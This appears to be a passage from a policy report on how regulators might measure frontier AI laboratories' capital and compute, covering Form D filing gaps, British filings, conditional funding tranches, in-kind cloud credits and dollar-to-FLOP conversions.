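A company that misses the Form D deadline keeps its exemption. SEC staff repeated this in January 2026, in the answers that Dunshee reprints, and told late filers only to make a good-faith effort to file as soon as practicable. The harshest consequence in the rules is losing the future use of Regulation D, which can happen only after a court has issued an order against the company for failing to file. Foley & Lardner (2025) report that many people in private equity therefore expected no penalty unless a company had also done something worse.

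The SEC challenged that expectation on 20 December 2024 by announcing three settlements over late or missing notices. GRID 202, an investment adviser, paid $60,000; Pipe Technologies, a financial technology company, paid $195,000; and Underdog Sports Holdings, a fantasy sports company, paid $175,000 (SEC, 2024). None admitted or denied the findings. The offerings raised nearly $300 million in total, so the combined penalties of $430,000 were about 0.14% of the money raised. At the same rate, a laboratory that failed to report a $1 billion round would pay about $1.4 million. The SEC doesn't set penalties by such a formula, but a penalty of that size is unlikely to worry a company with a billion dollars.

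The cases may not apply to a typical AI laboratory. All three companies had advertised their offerings, according to Ashurst's *SEC Files Charges for Failures to Effect Form D Filings* (2025). A company that has advertised can't easily claim that its offering wasn't public, so it lacks the Section 4(a)(2) fallback available to a laboratory that privately invites a few funds. National Law Review's *SEC Charges Companies for Failing to Timely File Form D* (2025) took the settlements as a sign that the agency had become serious about the form, which may be right for companies that sell openly.

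Form D has not become more informative since then. As of June 2026, the text of the filing rule had not changed since 2016. SEC commissioner Uyeda (2026) explained in *Remarks at the Small Business Capital Formation Advisory Committee Meeting* that the staff answers of January 2026 consolidate existing guidance. The SEC proposed extensive amendments in May 2026, but they concern registered offerings, according to Juarez, Pinedo and colleagues (2026) in *The SEC’s Proposal on Registered Offering Reform*.

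### How many rounds go unfiled

Kathleen Weiss Hanley and Qianqian Yu, finance professors at Lehigh University, tried to measure how often venture-backed companies file Form D. They took the rounds from 2009 to 2019 in VentureXpert, a commercial database of venture capital deals, and looked for a matching notice on EDGAR. They counted a notice as a match if it had the same company name and location and was filed within 90 days of the date in the database. They then dropped 520 deals whose notice came more than 180 days after the first sale, along with rounds where the amounts in the two sources differed by more than 50%.

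That left 44,049 rounds by 18,849 companies. Hanley and Yu found notices for 16,969 of the rounds (38.5%), so 61.5% had none. Their text gives the unfiled share as "approximately 58%", which may be left over from an earlier version of the data, since the introduction mentions a sample of almost 40,000 rounds. The study still seems to be a working paper, now under a slightly different title. Croft's summary for the university, *The Case of the Missing Form D*, gives the share only as "more than half". The difference between 58% and 61.5% is too small to affect what a regulator should conclude.

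The method could mislead by more than those three or four points. A company that files under an unfamiliar legal name may look like one that never filed. Both exclusions also remove rounds that did have a notice, which pushes the unfiled share up. VentureXpert draws partly on government filings, so unfiled rounds are less likely to enter the database, which pushes the share down. The choice of data also seems to matter a good deal. Hanley and Yu cite Ewens and Malenko (2020), who found that 31.5% of venture-backed companies in a rival database never filed, while about 54% of companies in Hanley and Yu's sample have no matching notice.

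A funding round can be lawful even if the company never filed a Form D. To see whether companies were using other exemptions, Hanley and Yu checked California, where most of the companies and investors were based. Most companies had filed neither a Form D nor the state's own exemption notice. They conclude that at least some probably relied on Regulation D and skipped the form to protect their privacy. That inference is reasonable, but without a filing nobody can tell which exemption a company intended to use.

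About 80% of the companies that filed met the 15-day deadline. Companies were more likely to file when a round was large, when it had many investors or investors spread over a wide area, and when the press had covered the company after an earlier round. Early-stage companies were less likely to file, as were those in biotechnology, pharmaceuticals and high technology. Companies were also less likely to file in industries with more giants, defined as firms with a market value over $50 billion. Hanley and Yu suggest that small companies fear drawing a giant's attention.

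There is also some evidence that filing attracts lawsuits. In the two years after a notice, companies were sued more often by patent trolls, firms that buy patents in order to sue over them. Companies that attract lawsuits might also be more likely to file, so Hanley and Yu looked at states that passed laws against patent trolls at different times. Companies in those states filed more often once a law protected them, which suggests that fear of being sued had kept some from filing.

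### Billion-dollar AI rounds

The 61% figure cannot be assumed to hold for frontier laboratories, because venture rounds above $1 billion were rare before 2020 and the study gives no separate filing rate for them. Its findings also point in opposite directions for a company like SSI. A $5 billion round reported worldwide is hard to hide, and both its size and the publicity should make filing more likely. But SSI is also an early-stage technology company with secrets to protect and some competitors worth trillions of dollars, which should make filing less likely.

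The usual motives for secrecy are probably weaker for frontier AI laboratories. They often announce their funding to attract staff, and a patent troll can learn that SSI has money without searching EDGAR. If a well-known laboratory has no notice for a billion-dollar round, it seems more likely to have used an exemption that requires no notice than to have wanted to hide the round. It may also have filed under another name. An empty EDGAR search is therefore very weak evidence that a laboratory has raised nothing.

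Rounds that appear neither on EDGAR nor in the press are the most likely to go undetected. Hanley and Yu could count unfiled rounds only because a commercial database had recorded them from another source. A laboratory that raised $700 million from two discreet investors under Section 4(a)(2) might not appear in any data of this kind, and nobody knows how many such laboratories exist.

A law with a capital test that relied on Form D alone could also make the record worse, because it would give laboratories a new reason not to file. If companies will skip a free form to avoid patent suits, some would surely skip it to avoid safety audits, since they would keep the exemption and face only a small fine.

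### British filings, prospectuses and press announcements

British filings are more useful for this purpose. When a British company issues new shares, it must file a return of allotment at Companies House, the public register, within a month. The return gives the number of shares issued, the amount paid for each (including any premium over face value), any amount still unpaid, and a description of any non-cash payment. Together, a company's returns provide a dated history of the equity it has raised, with paid and unpaid sums listed separately, a distinction missing from xAI's notice. The requirement applies whatever the investor's nationality, and the company's officers commit an offence if it fails to file.

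However, the return covers shares but not loans, and it covers only the British company. If investors buy shares in an American parent that then funds a laboratory in London, Companies House receives no record of what they paid the parent.

British private companies, unlike most American ones, must also publish annual accounts. But a company can count as small by meeting only two of three limits, on turnover, assets and staff, so a laboratory with negligible sales and forty employees could qualify even if it held billions. It could then usually skip the audit and publish much less. Like SB 53's revenue threshold, these limits can miss a developer with a lot of capital but little revenue.

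A prospectus, the document a company publishes when it first sells shares on a stock market, is far more thorough. Its audited accounts include a cash flow statement showing how much the company received each year from issuing shares and from borrowing, how much it repaid, and how much it spent on equipment. The prospectus also explains how the company plans to use the new money. Investors can sue over false statements, so the company's lawyers have a strong reason to be careful. But most companies publish a prospectus only years after their first large funding rounds, and a company like SSI may never do so.

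Press announcements are often the earliest record of capital raised and the least reliable. They may combine equity with debt, or money received with money only pledged, and nobody has to correct them when an investor pays less than it pledged. The $1 billion gap between press totals for SSI doesn't affect whether it meets a $500 million threshold, but similar imprecision could matter for a company near the threshold.

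| Record | When it appears | What it shows about funding | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form D | Within 15 days of the first sale | Amount offered, and amount sold at that date | Later payments, most loans, foreign sales, any round under Section 4(a)(2) |
| British return of allotment | Within a month of issuing shares | Price per share, paid and unpaid amounts, non-cash payment | Loans, and shares in a foreign parent |
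| Stock-market prospectus | When the company goes public | Audited cash from shares and loans, year by year | Every company that stays private |
| Press announcement | Often on the day of the deal, sometimes before | A headline total, often with investors' names | Conditions, the mix of debt and equity, later changes |

An AI regulator with the power to demand information could ask a laboratory for a dated list of the cash it has received, its outstanding signed commitments and its debts, then check the answers against bank records. It would then need Form D mainly to find companies to ask. The form suits that purpose fairly well, since a notice that reports a large amount of securities sold and lists a famous researcher as a director is enough reason to request information from the company.

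## Funding that arrives in instalments or as computing services

A laboratory that announces a $10 billion round may have far less than $10 billion to spend. Investors often pay in instalments, called tranches, which may be due only if the laboratory meets a stated condition. Some investors supply chips or cloud services instead of cash. A law based on capital raised would therefore need rules for when to count promised money and how to value chips and cloud services, and those rules could change which laboratories it covers.

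### The usual conditions on a tranche

An investor who pays in tranches can keep the later ones if the laboratory disappoints. In large AI deals, the conditions tend to be of four kinds:

- A corporate restructuring. The laboratory must change its legal form or its rules for sharing profits, usually so that investors can hold ordinary shares.
- A technical or revenue milestone. The laboratory must train a model that passes agreed tests, or reach a certain level of sales.
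- A stock-market listing. The investor pays, or pays sooner, when the laboratory's shares start trading publicly.
- Capacity switched on. The investor pays as each block of data-centre capacity starts running.

How useful a payment is as a warning depends on the condition attached to it. If the condition is a technical milestone, the laboratory must train the model before it is paid, so a regulator that waits for the payment learns of the laboratory too late. Payments tied to new capacity also arrive after the chips do. A payment tied to sales adds little to a revenue test like California's, because the laboratory already has revenue to count by the time it earns the payment. A restructuring depends mostly on lawyers and officials, so a payment tied to one reveals almost nothing about what the laboratory is training.

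### SoftBank's $40 billion for OpenAI

On 31 March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank signed a binding agreement to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, according to its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). SoftBank was due to pay $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December. The December payment would fall to $10 billion if OpenAI's for-profit arm did not rewrite its rules for dividing profits among investors by the end of the year, or by early 2026 in some circumstances.

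The firm commitment was therefore $20 billion, half the headline figure. SoftBank also planned to pass up to $10 billion of the total to co-investors, which could reduce its own share to $30 billion. SoftBank contributed $7.5 billion to the first payment, which closed on 15 April, according to its annual report (SoftBank, 2025). A journalist writing that month could correctly have given any of five figures for the deal, from $7.5 billion to $40 billion.

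SoftBank at first bought rights that would convert into shares once OpenAI had restructured, so a law that counted only share sales could have recorded nothing for most of the year.

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose it. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion, three-quarters of its share, on 26 December. Co-investors contributed $11 billion, more than planned, which brought the round to $41 billion, slightly above the headline figure, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

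In February 2026 SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI, subject only to what SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) calls customary closing conditions. It scheduled three payments of $10 billion, for 1 April, 1 July and 1 October, and made the first two on time. SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) notes that a public listing of OpenAI could have brought the third forward.

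An instalment due on a fixed date is more certain than one that depends on a milestone, but the investor still has to find the money. SoftBank borrowed the whole of the first tranche on the day it paid, according to SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026), and did the same for the July tranche. The money came from a $40 billion loan facility it had arranged in March, a month after promising the investment (SoftBank's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026)). If lenders had refused, OpenAI would have had a valid claim against SoftBank but might not have received the cash.

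### Nvidia's letter of intent

On 22 September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. A letter of intent describes a planned deal and usually doesn't oblige anyone to complete it. Nvidia (2025) stated that it "intends to invest" the money progressively as OpenAI deployed at least ten gigawatts of data centres running on Nvidia's systems. The first gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, was due in the second half of 2026. Outlook Business' *Nvidia-OpenAI $100Bn Partnership* describes a first payment of $10 billion, with the rest released gigawatt by gigawatt.

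The companies expected to settle the details within weeks. But in December, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the companies still had no definitive agreement (Fortune (2025)). On 1 February 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" (Fortune (2026)). Later that month, Nvidia warned in its annual filing that it might not complete any investment in OpenAI (The Energy Mag, *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026)).

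About a week later the companies had a deal for $30 billion, according to CTV News. Huang said the full $100 billion was "probably not in the cards" because OpenAI planned to go public (Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026)). A planned listing can therefore speed up one investor's payment but lead another to invest less than planned, because a company that can sell shares to the public needs private investors less.

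By 26 April 2026, Nvidia had paid OpenAI at most $18.6 billion of the $30 billion, and probably less. That was Nvidia's total investment in private companies and infrastructure funds in the quarter ending that day (Nvidia, 2026). At that date, Nvidia had also promised $27 billion of further investments, subject to "certain contingencies" that the filing doesn't explain.

The next quarterly report, to 26 July, is somewhat more detailed. Nvidia (2026) listed $25 billion of promised equity investments, of which it expected to pay $18 billion by January 2027 and the rest over the following three years. The recipients include companies that make AI models, but the report doesn't name them. Nvidia bought its stake in SSI that July, but these accounts don't show whether it had already paid the reported $5 billion or whether that sum was part of the $25 billion still promised.

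OpenAI had already raised so much that counting the full $100 billion would not have changed its classification. But for a new laboratory with only one large backer, a letter of intent might be the only evidence that it should be covered.

### Amazon's milestones for Anthropic

In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain commercial milestones, which press reports don't specify. In return, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud technology. These terms come from Bloomberg Law's *Amazon, Anthropic Expand Strategic Collaboration* (2026). Amazon had previously invested $8 billion, according to The News, so its contributions total $13 billion without the conditional funding and up to $33 billion with it.

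Anthropic has promised to spend an average of at least $10 billion a year, so Amazon's first $5 billion would cover only about six months. The rest has to come from customers or other investors.

| Deal | Headline | Binding at announcement | What the rest depended on | Known payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank and OpenAI, March 2025 | Up to $40 billion | $20 billion | Restructuring | $41 billion by 26 December 2025, including co-investors |
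| Nvidia and OpenAI, September 2025 | Up to $100 billion | Nothing | Each gigawatt deployed | A $30 billion deal replaced it; at most $18.6 billion paid by 26 April 2026 |
| SoftBank and OpenAI, February 2026 | $30 billion | $30 billion, with customary conditions | Calendar dates | $20 billion by 1 July 2026 |
| Amazon and Anthropic, April 2026 | Up to $25 billion | $5 billion | Commercial milestones | $5 billion, due at once |

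Four cases are too few to establish how often a conditional promise fails, and these are among the largest and best-documented deals in the industry. But they suggest that a signed contract predicts payment better than a letter of intent does.

### Compute in place of cash

In-kind compute means chips, cloud credits or computing services that an investor supplies instead of money. The laboratory can spend cloud credits only with the company that issued them. An investor that makes chips can supply them in exchange for shares. An investor can also pay cash but require the laboratory to spend it on the investor's own services. This last arrangement is the hardest to spot because the laboratory's bank account and fundraising announcement both show ordinary money.

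SSI may have received some of its funding as computing time. Reuters reported in April 2025 that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had invested in SSI, and that SSI did its research mainly on TPUs, the AI chips Google designs and rents out. Neither company seems to have published the terms. If Alphabet paid cash and SSI rents the chips at an ordinary price, the investment is ordinary capital. But if Alphabet paid partly in computing time, some of the roughly $3 billion SSI had reportedly raised by then could not be spent on salaries or another company's chips.

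The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, is one of the few outsiders to have read contracts like these. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to answer questions about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), came out a year later.

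FTC staff found that the partnerships required the developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud services, an arrangement they call "circular spending". They write that the cloud company is, to a significant extent, investing by providing computing. Internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the investment and the cloud contract as linked, although one of the cloud companies had said publicly that separate teams handled the two.

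The documents also help explain why cloud companies agree to these deals. One cloud company noted that it was taking little risk, because if its partner ran out of money, it could use the machines itself or rent them to someone else. A financial investor doesn't have that option, so it might refuse to invest the same sum in the same laboratory.

Developers can commit to spending large sums with their investors. The FTC put Google's investment in Anthropic at $2.55 billion, while Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, excluding any commitment made in return for Amazon's latest $4 billion. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, but FTC staff could report only that OpenAI's spending commitment was in the "billions". The staff could demand confidential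 documents but took these totals from press reports and company statements, and they redacted much of the contracts' contents.

Even the investment totals combine money paid with money promised. Google's figure includes an agreement to invest "up to" $2 billion. The FTC describes $13 billion of Microsoft's total as already invested, but the company filing it cites refers to "total funding commitments" of that amount, which may include money Microsoft had yet to pay. A statute will have to define this distinction carefully, because an agency with access to the contracts can still blur it in a summary table.

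Some support for developers has no obvious price. Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use and in 2020 described it as one of the five largest publicly disclosed supercomputers in the world. The FTC found at least one partnership in which the companies exchanged employees.

An investor can support a laboratory without transferring anything. In August 2026 Nvidia guaranteed part of OpenAI's future lease and power payments at a data-centre campus in Ohio, up to $105 billion (Nvidia). Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults. In return for the guarantee, the campus will use Nvidia's systems almost exclusively. The guarantees take effect as the leases begin, from fiscal year 2029. They may help OpenAI secure space that a landlord would otherwise refuse it, but they add nothing to its capital raised. A laboratory's capital raised also stays the same when a special-purpose vehicle,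 a company set up for a single transaction, buys chips and leases them to the laboratory.

### One deal counted twice

Anthropic plans to spend Amazon's $5 billion investment on Amazon chips, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic gets $5B investment from Amazon* (2026). The same money therefore counts as capital raised and pays for the first part of the $100 billion cloud commitment. A regulator that added capital raised to compute commitments would count it twice and get $105 billion, although Anthropic will receive only about $100 billion of computing.

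Suppose an investor pays a laboratory $1 billion for shares, and the laboratory signs a contract to spend $1 billion on the investor's cloud. Over the next few years all the cash returns to the investor, and the laboratory uses $1 billion of computing. A regulator that wants to know what the laboratory can train should count $1 billion. Adding the two figures would give $2 billion by counting the same money twice, and subtracting one from the other would give zero because no cash is left.

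Money that a supplier invests in a developer should count in full even if the developer spends it on the supplier's products, because a chip bought with that money trains a model just as well as any other. On the FTC's figures, subtracting such spending would give Google's support for Anthropic a value of at least minus $450 million, even though Anthropic had gained billions of dollars' worth of computing. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) notes that Nvidia has drawn criticism for investing in its own customers. Such deals can make demand for a supplier's products look stronger than it is, which is a serious matter for the supplier's shareholders but does not reduce the developer's computing.

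Double counting is a problem when a law adds capital raised and compute commitments together. Such a law needs a rule that subtracts any part of a compute contract that an investor's money has already paid for. A law that covers any laboratory passing either a capital threshold or a compute threshold avoids the problem because it tests each figure separately, and it seems easier to write and enforce.

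### What a credit is worth

Unlike cash, $1 billion of in-kind compute can be valued in at least three ways. The first is the list price, the public rate for a customer with no special terms. The second is the market price, which a well-informed customer of similar size would pay after discounts. The third is the supplier's cost. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75% in the quarter to April 2026, so chips it sells for $1 billion cost it about $250 million to supply.

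List and market prices can differ widely. FTC staff found that Google publicly offered about 56% off some GPU services in the United States to customers who committed for three years. Some discounts that cloud companies gave their AI partners were much larger than certain advertised discounts. A guide for ordinary Amazon customers described a 6% discount as reasonable for someone spending $1 million a year. The staff didn't study the discounts other large customers negotiated privately, so the market price for a frontier developer is unclear.

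Market price seems the right measure for this purpose because it shows how much money the laboratory would otherwise have needed. The supplier's cost is useful for judging the investor's risk, but a backer's high profit margins don't reduce the amount of training the laboratory can do. List price is the easiest to check, and New York's original RAISE Act used published prices to value training runs. But with credits, list price can make a laboratory look more than twice as rich as it is.

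Credits are worth less than cash to most laboratories, even when valued at market price. A laboratory can't pay researchers with them, they may expire, and they tie the laboratory to one supplier. The laboratory may also use them to store data or answer customers' questions instead of training models.

### A $10 billion round under four rules

An invented company, Merrow AI, shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Merrow has no revenue and has raised nothing before. On 15 January 2027 it announces a $10 billion investment from a cloud company under a letter of intent. The two sign a binding contract on 1 April, with these terms:

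- $2 billion in cash on the day of signing;
- $4 billion in cloud credits, priced at list and available the same day;
- $2 billion in cash when a Merrow model passes an agreed set of tests; and
- $2 billion in cash if Merrow's annual revenue exceeds $500 million by the end of 2029.

Merrow's new model passes the tests on 1 December 2027. Its sales never reach the target, so the last $2 billion lapses.

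Suppose a law covers frontier developers that have raised more than $3 billion. It could count the announced total, all signed commitments (including payments that still depend on a condition), only the cash received, or the cash received plus the market value of any credits that Merrow can use. To value the credits, assume that a customer of Merrow's size could get the 56% discount that Google advertised. The credits are then worth 44% of $4 billion, or $1.76 billion.

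| Date | Headline | Signed commitments | Cash received | Cash plus credits at market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2027: announcement | $10 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 April 2027: contract and first payment | $10 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion | $3.76 billion |
| 1 December 2027: model passes the tests | $10 billion | $10 billion | $4 billion | $5.76 billion |
| 1 January 2030: revenue target missed | $10 billion | $8 billion | $4 billion | $5.76 billion |
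| Above $3 billion from | 15 January 2027 | 1 April 2027 | 1 December 2027 | 1 April 2027 |

Every rule eventually covers Merrow, but the first and last dates are more than ten months apart. The cash rule covers it last, because Merrow must train its new model to earn the December payment and so crosses the threshold only after the model exists. In the eight months before that, it holds credits that could pay for about thirteen runs of 10^26 operations at Halden Labs' price of $133 million each. If the model had failed its tests, Merrow's cash would have stayed at $2 billion and the cash rule would never have covered it.

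The discount in the fourth rule is uncertain, but any discount below 75% puts Merrow above $3 billion, because the credits are then worth more than $1 billion. A legislature could avoid arguments over valuation by setting a standard discount, such as 50%, and letting a company apply for a different one if it has evidence.

The date on which credits become usable matters more. If the cloud company released them in four equal batches a year apart, the first batch would add only $440 million at market price, although the contract would still show all $4 billion. Merrow's total would then be $2.44 billion in April, and it would cross the threshold in December, as it would under the cash rule.

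### Early warning and money that never arrives

A regulator that counts announced sums can act eleven weeks earlier than one that counts signed commitments. The extra time could be useful if a laboratory is about to start a large training run, but the regulator would also cover companies whose investors never sign. Nvidia and OpenAI took more than five months to turn their letter of intent into a contract, which was for less than a third of the original sum. A small laboratory whose deal shrank in the same way might have to write a safety framework because of money it never receives. If legal duties depended on announced sums, laboratories might also announce smaller ones.

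Signed commitments are a better starting point than Form D's amount-sold line, because a contract sets out what is still to come and on what conditions, and a regulator can ask to see it. But counting every signed promise can overstate how much money a laboratory has. If an investor paid a laboratory $100 million at signing and promised $9.9 billion more for reaching distant milestones, the laboratory would count as a $10 billion company even though it could barely pay for one large training run.

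Leaving out conditional payments would solve that problem. Merrow's unconditional total at signing would be $6 billion with the credits at list price, or $3.76 billion at market price, and either amount would pass the threshold. But a law that excluded all conditional payments could also exclude money that is nearly certain. SoftBank's extra $20 billion for OpenAI was still conditional in September 2025, a month before the restructuring went through. A regulator could estimate how likely each condition is to be met, but few would want to defend those estimates in court.

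It seems better to match each duty to how certain the money is. A large headline figure could justify a letter asking the laboratory what it has signed and what it plans to train. A laboratory with signed commitments above the threshold, conditional or not, could be required to notify the regulator before starting a frontier run. Heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, could begin once its cash and usable credits together pass the threshold. Merrow would receive the letter in January, and both duties would begin in April. The laboratory with $100 million in hand would have to give notice of a frontier run but wouldn't yet need a framework.

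The total must also fall when a promise lapses. When Merrow misses its revenue target, its signed commitments drop by $2 billion, but the change may not appear in any public record. Merrow would have good reason to report it, because a lower total might free it from a duty. Nobody has the same incentive to report that a tranche has arrived, so the law would have to require the laboratory to report each payment within a few days.

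## How much training a GPU purchase or cloud contract could support

A regulator that knows what a laboratory has spent on chips or cloud services can estimate how much training the money would buy. The arithmetic is simple, but its inputs vary widely. Companies announce their deals in dollars, chips, megawatts or years, which are hard to convert into one another. The estimate is an upper limit, because laboratories use most of their capacity for work other than training their best model.

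### Owned, rented, reserved and optional capacity

A laboratory that buys chips pays most of the cost at the start and can then use them for years. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known independent laboratories, own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, rents some of its chips to Anthropic and Google. A law that counted only owned chips would include chips that Anthropic uses in SpaceXAI's total and leave out nearly all the chips that OpenAI uses.

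A laboratory can use rented capacity now, paying by the hour or month, while reserved capacity becomes available later. For example, Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October 2026, describes $125–150 billion of capacity that should become available between 2028 and 2031, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. An option lets a laboratory buy more capacity without obliging it to, so it adds nothing to what the laboratory can train unless it is used.

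Exit rights can make a rental contract commit a developer to much less than its total value. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* describes two contracts that differ in this way. Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 whether or not it uses the capacity. Its contract with SpaceXAI is worth up to $120.5 billion, but after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can leave on 90 days' notice. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, those 90 days would cost Anthropic about $9 billion, far less than it owes Amazon. SpaceX disclosed an earlier version of the contract, at $1.25 billion a month with the same 90-day exit, in the prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes. Because SpaceXAI can also leave, Anthropic could lose this capacity at three months' notice, perhaps in the middle of a training run.

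### Converting dollars into FLOP

Training compute is the speed of a chip, multiplied by the time it runs and the number of chips, as Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain. Rental prices connect this to money, because a cloud company charges per GPU-hour, meaning one chip for one hour:

Training FLOP = (dollars ÷ price per GPU-hour) × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilization

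The 3,600 converts hours into seconds. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilization, it performs 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, in an hour. If that hour costs $2, a dollar buys 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP. A training run that reaches California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would then take about 69 million GPU-hours and cost about $139 million. A $1 billion contract would buy 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for seven such runs.

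Small changes in the inputs can change the estimated cost considerably. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) apply the same formula to two Chinese developers, with prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour. They assume utilization of only 15–35% for the main part of training, partly because the developers used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. Their most favorable inputs give a cost of about $120 million for 10^26 FLOP, and their least favorable give about $560 million. They assume still lower utilization for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. At 10% utilization, the $139 million run would cost $556 million.

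For a purchase, the regulator has to count chips and time. Suppose a laboratory pays $40,000 for each H100, including its share of the servers and network. With $1 billion it gets 25,000 chips, which perform 10^19 useful operations a second and reach 10^26 in about 116 days. Over four years they could perform 1.26 × 10^27, which is more than the same money would rent at $2 per chip-hour, though the owner would also have to pay for electricity and staff. But if enough chips were available, a renter could use the whole $1 billion in four months, while the owner's computing is spread over the four years.

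### A newer chip at 2026 prices

Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second at the same numerical precision. Training on it would cost less than half as much as on the H100 if the two rented for the same price, but the B200's rent has risen so quickly that this advantage seems to have disappeared.

The H100 contract prices below come from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which surveys buyers and sellers of computing. The H100 prices for October 2026 are the transaction price from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and Amazon's on-demand list price from IntuitionLabs. The spring B200 prices come from an index cited by the investor Tunguz, and the last B200 price comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). All rows assume 40%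 utilization.

| Chip, type of price and date | Price per GPU-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | What $1 billion buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $118 million | 8.5 × 10^26 |
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $163 million | 6.1 × 10^26 |
| H100, transactions, October 2026 | $2.74 | $190 million | 5.3 × 10^26 |
| H100, Amazon on demand, October 2026 | $6.88 | $478 million | 2.1 × 10^26 |
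| B200, index, early March 2026 | $2.31 | $71 million | 14 × 10^26 |
| B200, index, late April 2026 | $4.95 | $153 million | 6.5 × 10^26 |
| B200, implied price, late November 2026 | $9.52 | $294 million | 3.4 × 10^26 |

The November price is higher than some other trackers show, so the jump since April may partly reflect a different method. The rise itself is less doubtful, since the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that B200 rents had risen 120% since January and H100 rents 35%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise largely to demand for running models, and notes that H100s can still offer the best value for training. A laboratory renting B200s at these prices may be paying to answer customers faster.

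The H100 rows for October also differ by a factor of 2.5, so a statute would have to specify which price applies. Large laboratories mostly sign four- or five-year contracts at privately negotiated prices, so estimates based on public list prices will usually understate how much training they can buy.

### How a fixed dollar line drifts

Suppose a law covers any developer with compute commitments above $500 million. That sum bought 7 × 10^26 FLOP at the B200 price of early March 2026, but only 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP at the late November price. The same law would therefore have begun to cover companies with about a quarter as much compute.

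Falling prices, by contrast, increase the amount of compute that a fixed dollar line corresponds to. Before late 2025, most observers expected H100 rents to drop considerably as newer chips arrived, according to SemiAnalysis. They may still drop. If the cost of an operation halved every two years, a $500 million line that corresponds to 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP at $2 an hour would correspond to 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP after four years. A laboratory could then reach 10^26 FLOP for about $35 million, which is far below the $500 million line and also below the $100 million cost line in New York's original RAISE Act.

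Heim and Koessler point out that as computing gets cheaper, more companies with modest resources can cross a threshold set in FLOP, and regulation becomes more burdensome for them. A dollar threshold that is set too high instead misses more developers as prices fall.

A legislature could adjust its dollar threshold each year using a published price. In late 2026 S&P Global Energy began daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips, including the H100 and B200. These assessments might serve as a reference, but they cover on-demand and interruptible rentals in the United States, whereas laboratories rent mostly under long contracts, and many also use chips designed by Google or Amazon. The regulator would also need to know each contract's signing date. According to SemiAnalysis's figures, a laboratory that signed for $1 billion of H100 time in October 2025 got 38% more hours than one that signed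 in March 2026.

### What a training run leaves out

The formula assumes that a laboratory spends every dollar on one successful training run. In practice, the laboratory first needs to run many smaller experiments, some of which fail. It also generates synthetic data (training material produced by other models) and may train models that it never releases.

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only 9.6% paid for the final training runs of released models. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers whose listing documents disclose their research computing. These figures are rough guides because they cover only three companies and have wide error margins. Final runs also use chips more fully than experiments do, so their share of operations is probably somewhat larger than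 their share of spending.

Serving customers uses another part of a developer's computing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 computing to answer users and the other half for research and development, including training. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27% of that went to serving paying customers. Free access took up to 7% more, which leaves at least 66% for training, research and the company's own use of its models.

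Suppose a laboratory with $1 billion of computing used 66% of it for research and development, and 10–23% of that share for final training runs. It would spend between $66 million and $152 million on those runs. At $2 per H100-hour, that buys about 0.5 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with the formula's limit of 7.2 × 10^26. A $1 billion contract might therefore not support any run above California's threshold, especially if the laboratory trains several models.

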